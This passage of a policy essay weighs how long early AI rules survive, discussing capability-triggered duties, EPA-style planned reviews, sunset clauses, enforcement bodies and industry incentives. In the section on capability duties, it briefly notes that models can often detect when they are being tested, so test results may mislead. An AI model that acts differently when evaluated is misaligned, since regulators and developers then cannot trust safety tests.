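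A rule that targets developers should become obsolete more slowly than one based on a computing threshold, since a company can't escape it by changing its training method. It would cover only five to ten American companies, and Foarta and colleagues' models suggest that a few large firms lobby more effectively than many small ones. But a narrow rule gives everyone else little reason to oppose it. The Illinois biometric law, for example, exempted most financial institutions, and the Texas age-verification law exempted most general websites.

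### Duties that begin when a capability appears

A law can name a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and impose duties only on developers whose models have it. Lawmakers should find such a law easier to pass because companies have less reason to fight a duty that does not yet affect them. An essay in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, similarly proposes passing laws now whose rules depend on the effects AI turns out to have.

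Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research unintentionally barely restricted scientists until they could keep embryos alive for nearly that long. Parliament has so far kept the limit, even though scientists can now do this.

The political risk comes when the duty starts. By then a developer will have spent heavily on the model, and permission to sell it will be worth far more than when the law passed. The developer is like the firm in Coate and Morris's model that has already moved to sector B. Legislators in Colorado and the EU postponed AI duties that had fixed start dates, and a start date that depends on a disputed test result would be even easier to postpone. Some duties could begin at an earlier warning level, so that companies pay for safeguards before they have a finished product to protect.

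Someone also has to decide whether a model has the ability. AI companies already make such decisions under their own safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, so the duty applied without proof. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that all three top developers have recently retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. Test results can also mislead, because models can often detect that they are being tested.

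Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also think much of the value of early regulation lies in collecting evidence before a danger is clear, which a law can't do if all its duties take effect only once the danger appears. Testing and reporting would therefore have to start before the other duties, which would give companies something to oppose today, though complying would be fairly cheap.

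### Planned review

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, Rowell and Wiener (2026) recommend adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Officials would review each rule periodically and update it as they learned more, because they know little at the start and the technology keeps changing. Where a technology might cause extreme harm, Rowell and Wiener want officials to specify the worst outcomes and use scenarios to plan for them before any sign of them appears. Rowell and Wiener also expect companies to evade rules or organise against them, so they recommend preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it.

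Governments often promise such reviews but seldom carry them out. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found 32 reported American initiatives for revisiting old rules. Only five combined a commitment to reconsider the rule with an organised effort to gather new evidence. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them.

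The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. The agency missed deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed how it measured soot and dust. After studies linked illness mainly to small particles, it stopped counting all suspended particles and counted only those under 10 micrometres across. It later set limits for those under 2.5. AI regulators would have to make a similar change if training computation stopped being a useful measure.

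Congress imposed the air pollution reviews on the EPA, and McCray and colleagues found that outsiders had usually pushed for such programmes. Agencies dislike reopening old arguments and have little money for it. Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing, and campaigners may fear repeated contests with richer opponents. All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided what to do about it.

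The EU AI Act provides for regular reviews, but Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* points out that the Commission "may" propose revisions when technology changes but doesn't have to. The EPA's history suggests that a review needs a deadline enforceable in court.

A rule that officials keep revising may not count as surviving under the definition used for the other cases, because its requirements change. Yet the air standards have lasted as a programme for decades, partly because the EPA could change the limits without asking Congress to rewrite the law. Each review also gives the industry another chance to seek weaker limits, so a rule with wealthy opponents and no organised defenders could be weakened a little each time.

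### Sunset clauses

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, would let AI statutes expire unless evidence justified renewing them. They also favour "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until regulators have the staff and standards to enforce it. The European Commission suggested a similar delay for its high-risk rules, but legislators chose fixed dates. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will adopt these clauses, since they would have to pay for evaluations and defend revisions that looked like backtracking.

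A company that dislikes a law normally has to persuade the legislature to change it, but if the law has a sunset clause, the company only has to block its renewal. A restriction with a sunset clause therefore loses the main advantage of being written early. The ban on taxing internet access was renewed because a rich industry wanted it, whereas a restriction on AI companies would face opposition from the industry.

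Suppose a law expires every five years unless renewed, and has an 80% chance of renewal each time. About half of such laws would survive three renewals. Ordinary changes, at a rate of 4.5% a year, would separately alter or end about half over the same fifteen years. With both risks, about a quarter would remain unchanged.

A legislature could make the duty to test dangerous models permanent and let only the computing threshold expire. Every few years, the threshold would fall back to a stricter default unless an agency set a new one, so companies would have a reason to want it updated.

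### Who enforces the rule

A single agency can stop enforcing a rule after an election, as the SEC did with its cases against crypto exchanges. Private lawsuits protected the Illinois biometric law from that risk, but they suit frontier AI less well. A worker whose employer scanned a fingerprint without consent is easy to identify, but if a developer skips a safety test, there may be no particular victim until an accident harms thousands of people. Lawmakers could set fixed damages and let employees or customers sue, but very large awards also lead companies to seek amendments, as happened in Illinois.

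An agency can employ specialists, who are better placed than a court to judge whether a developer's tests are adequate. Governments don't yet have many of these specialists. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

American officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation, which would leave much of the work to the industry. Every frontier developer would have to obey the organisation's rules, which it would enforce directly. A developer could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court, according to an article in Lawfare. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is one such organisation.

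Such an organisation would probably be hard to abolish, because its members would have spent money on it and would fear something stricter in its place. The Lawfare article argues that careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with its supervisor can prevent companies from writing weak rules for themselves. Whether or not this works, the organisation's survival would be little evidence that its rules were strong.

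### Giving firms a reason to defend a rule

A rule should keep more support from firms if most of the cost of complying is a one-time expense. Developers have to repeat safety testing for every new model, whereas building secure facilities to protect models from theft is closer to a one-time expense.

Lawmakers can also offer companies something in return for accepting a rule. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer that tests a model well before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from some reporting duties. Ride-hailing and stablecoin companies accepted new requirements in exchange for clear legal status. A single national standard would be valuable to AI companies facing different laws in fifty states.

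The danger is that firms will defend a rule because it keeps competitors out. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that early technology laws tend to entrench big companies, which can shape the rules and afford to follow them. He cites a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Among small networks, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. SB 53 limits this problem by sparing smaller developers its strictest duties. That is fairer to newcomers, but it gives large companies less reason to defend the law, because they bear costs their smaller rivals avoid.

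### Early or late

Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices persist and that the period for making them is short. Their main evidence is the internet. Engineers designed its basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, although researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of those machines within a day. Officials dealt with individual incidents without changing the underlying design, and its weaknesses were hard to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

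This is better evidence about engineering than about law. A protocol persists because millions of machines need it to work with each other, but a legislature can replace a statute with one vote. Wansley's account of industries that became too strong to regulate while agencies waited for information better supports the argument about timing.

Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting. They call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping them. Dickinson finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. He adds that agencies face so many procedural demands that they often avoid updating their rules.

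They would rely mainly on general law that courts already apply. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a judge can apply defamation law. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, the court can ask whether its design was defective or its operator careless. Judges can adjust the law case by case, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislature could have foreseen.

But courts usually act after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for defamation, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier accept that lawmakers may need narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks. General law is also open to lobbying. Congress shielded websites from many lawsuits in 1996, and a House committee has voted to limit the liability of ride-hailing companies.

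Both sides expect early rules to last, but the cases only partly support this. The USDA's crop rules and the supersonic ban have lasted for decades, though the ban had few determined opponents for most of that time. Colorado's AI law and the American reporting rule each lasted less than two years. Early AI rules may therefore protect the public for less time than Bommasani and colleagues hope, and do less lasting damage than Dickinson and Frazier fear.

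A rule that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too weak, because AI companies have the money and motive to get it loosened, while nobody has comparable resources to get a weak rule strengthened. This is a reason to start with a somewhat strict rule when the industry already exists. It is a poor reason to ban a technology that has no industry yet, because there may be nobody to fight a mistaken ban.

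Some proposals fall between acting now and waiting. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier models should be safe and secure, and adding specific rules as understanding improves. Regulators would have to supervise companies closely in the meantime. This approach assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. Broad principles are less likely than specific rules to become obsolete, but a government that lost interest could stop applying them without amending the text.

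In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise before the risks are unmistakable, because once they are, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. This approach requires fewer restrictions on companies now, so it should meet less resistance. American federal programmes have ended at a rate of only about 1% a year, so an expert office may well outlast the rules it enforces.

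### Lasting rules and good rules

The argument over timing is partly about whether a rule should last. In 1975 California began requiring furniture foam to resist a small flame. Manufacturers met the test with flame-retardant chemicals, and the state's market was so large that the requirement in effect became a national standard. Dickinson and Frazier point to the chemicals' harm to health, which people understood only later. California did not replace the test until 2013.

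A rule that officials later relax may already have served its purpose, as the NIH guidelines on genetic engineering arguably had by the time tests gave reassuring results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) build an economic model of a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. A government following that advice would plan from the start to relax its restrictions.

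It is hard to tell a planned relaxation of a rule from a retreat under pressure, because the industry will ask for looser rules in either case. The EPA's air pollution reviews partly solve this problem. Before the agency decides whether to change a standard, its scientists write a public summary of the evidence and outside specialists check it, so anyone can compare the decision with what was known at the time.
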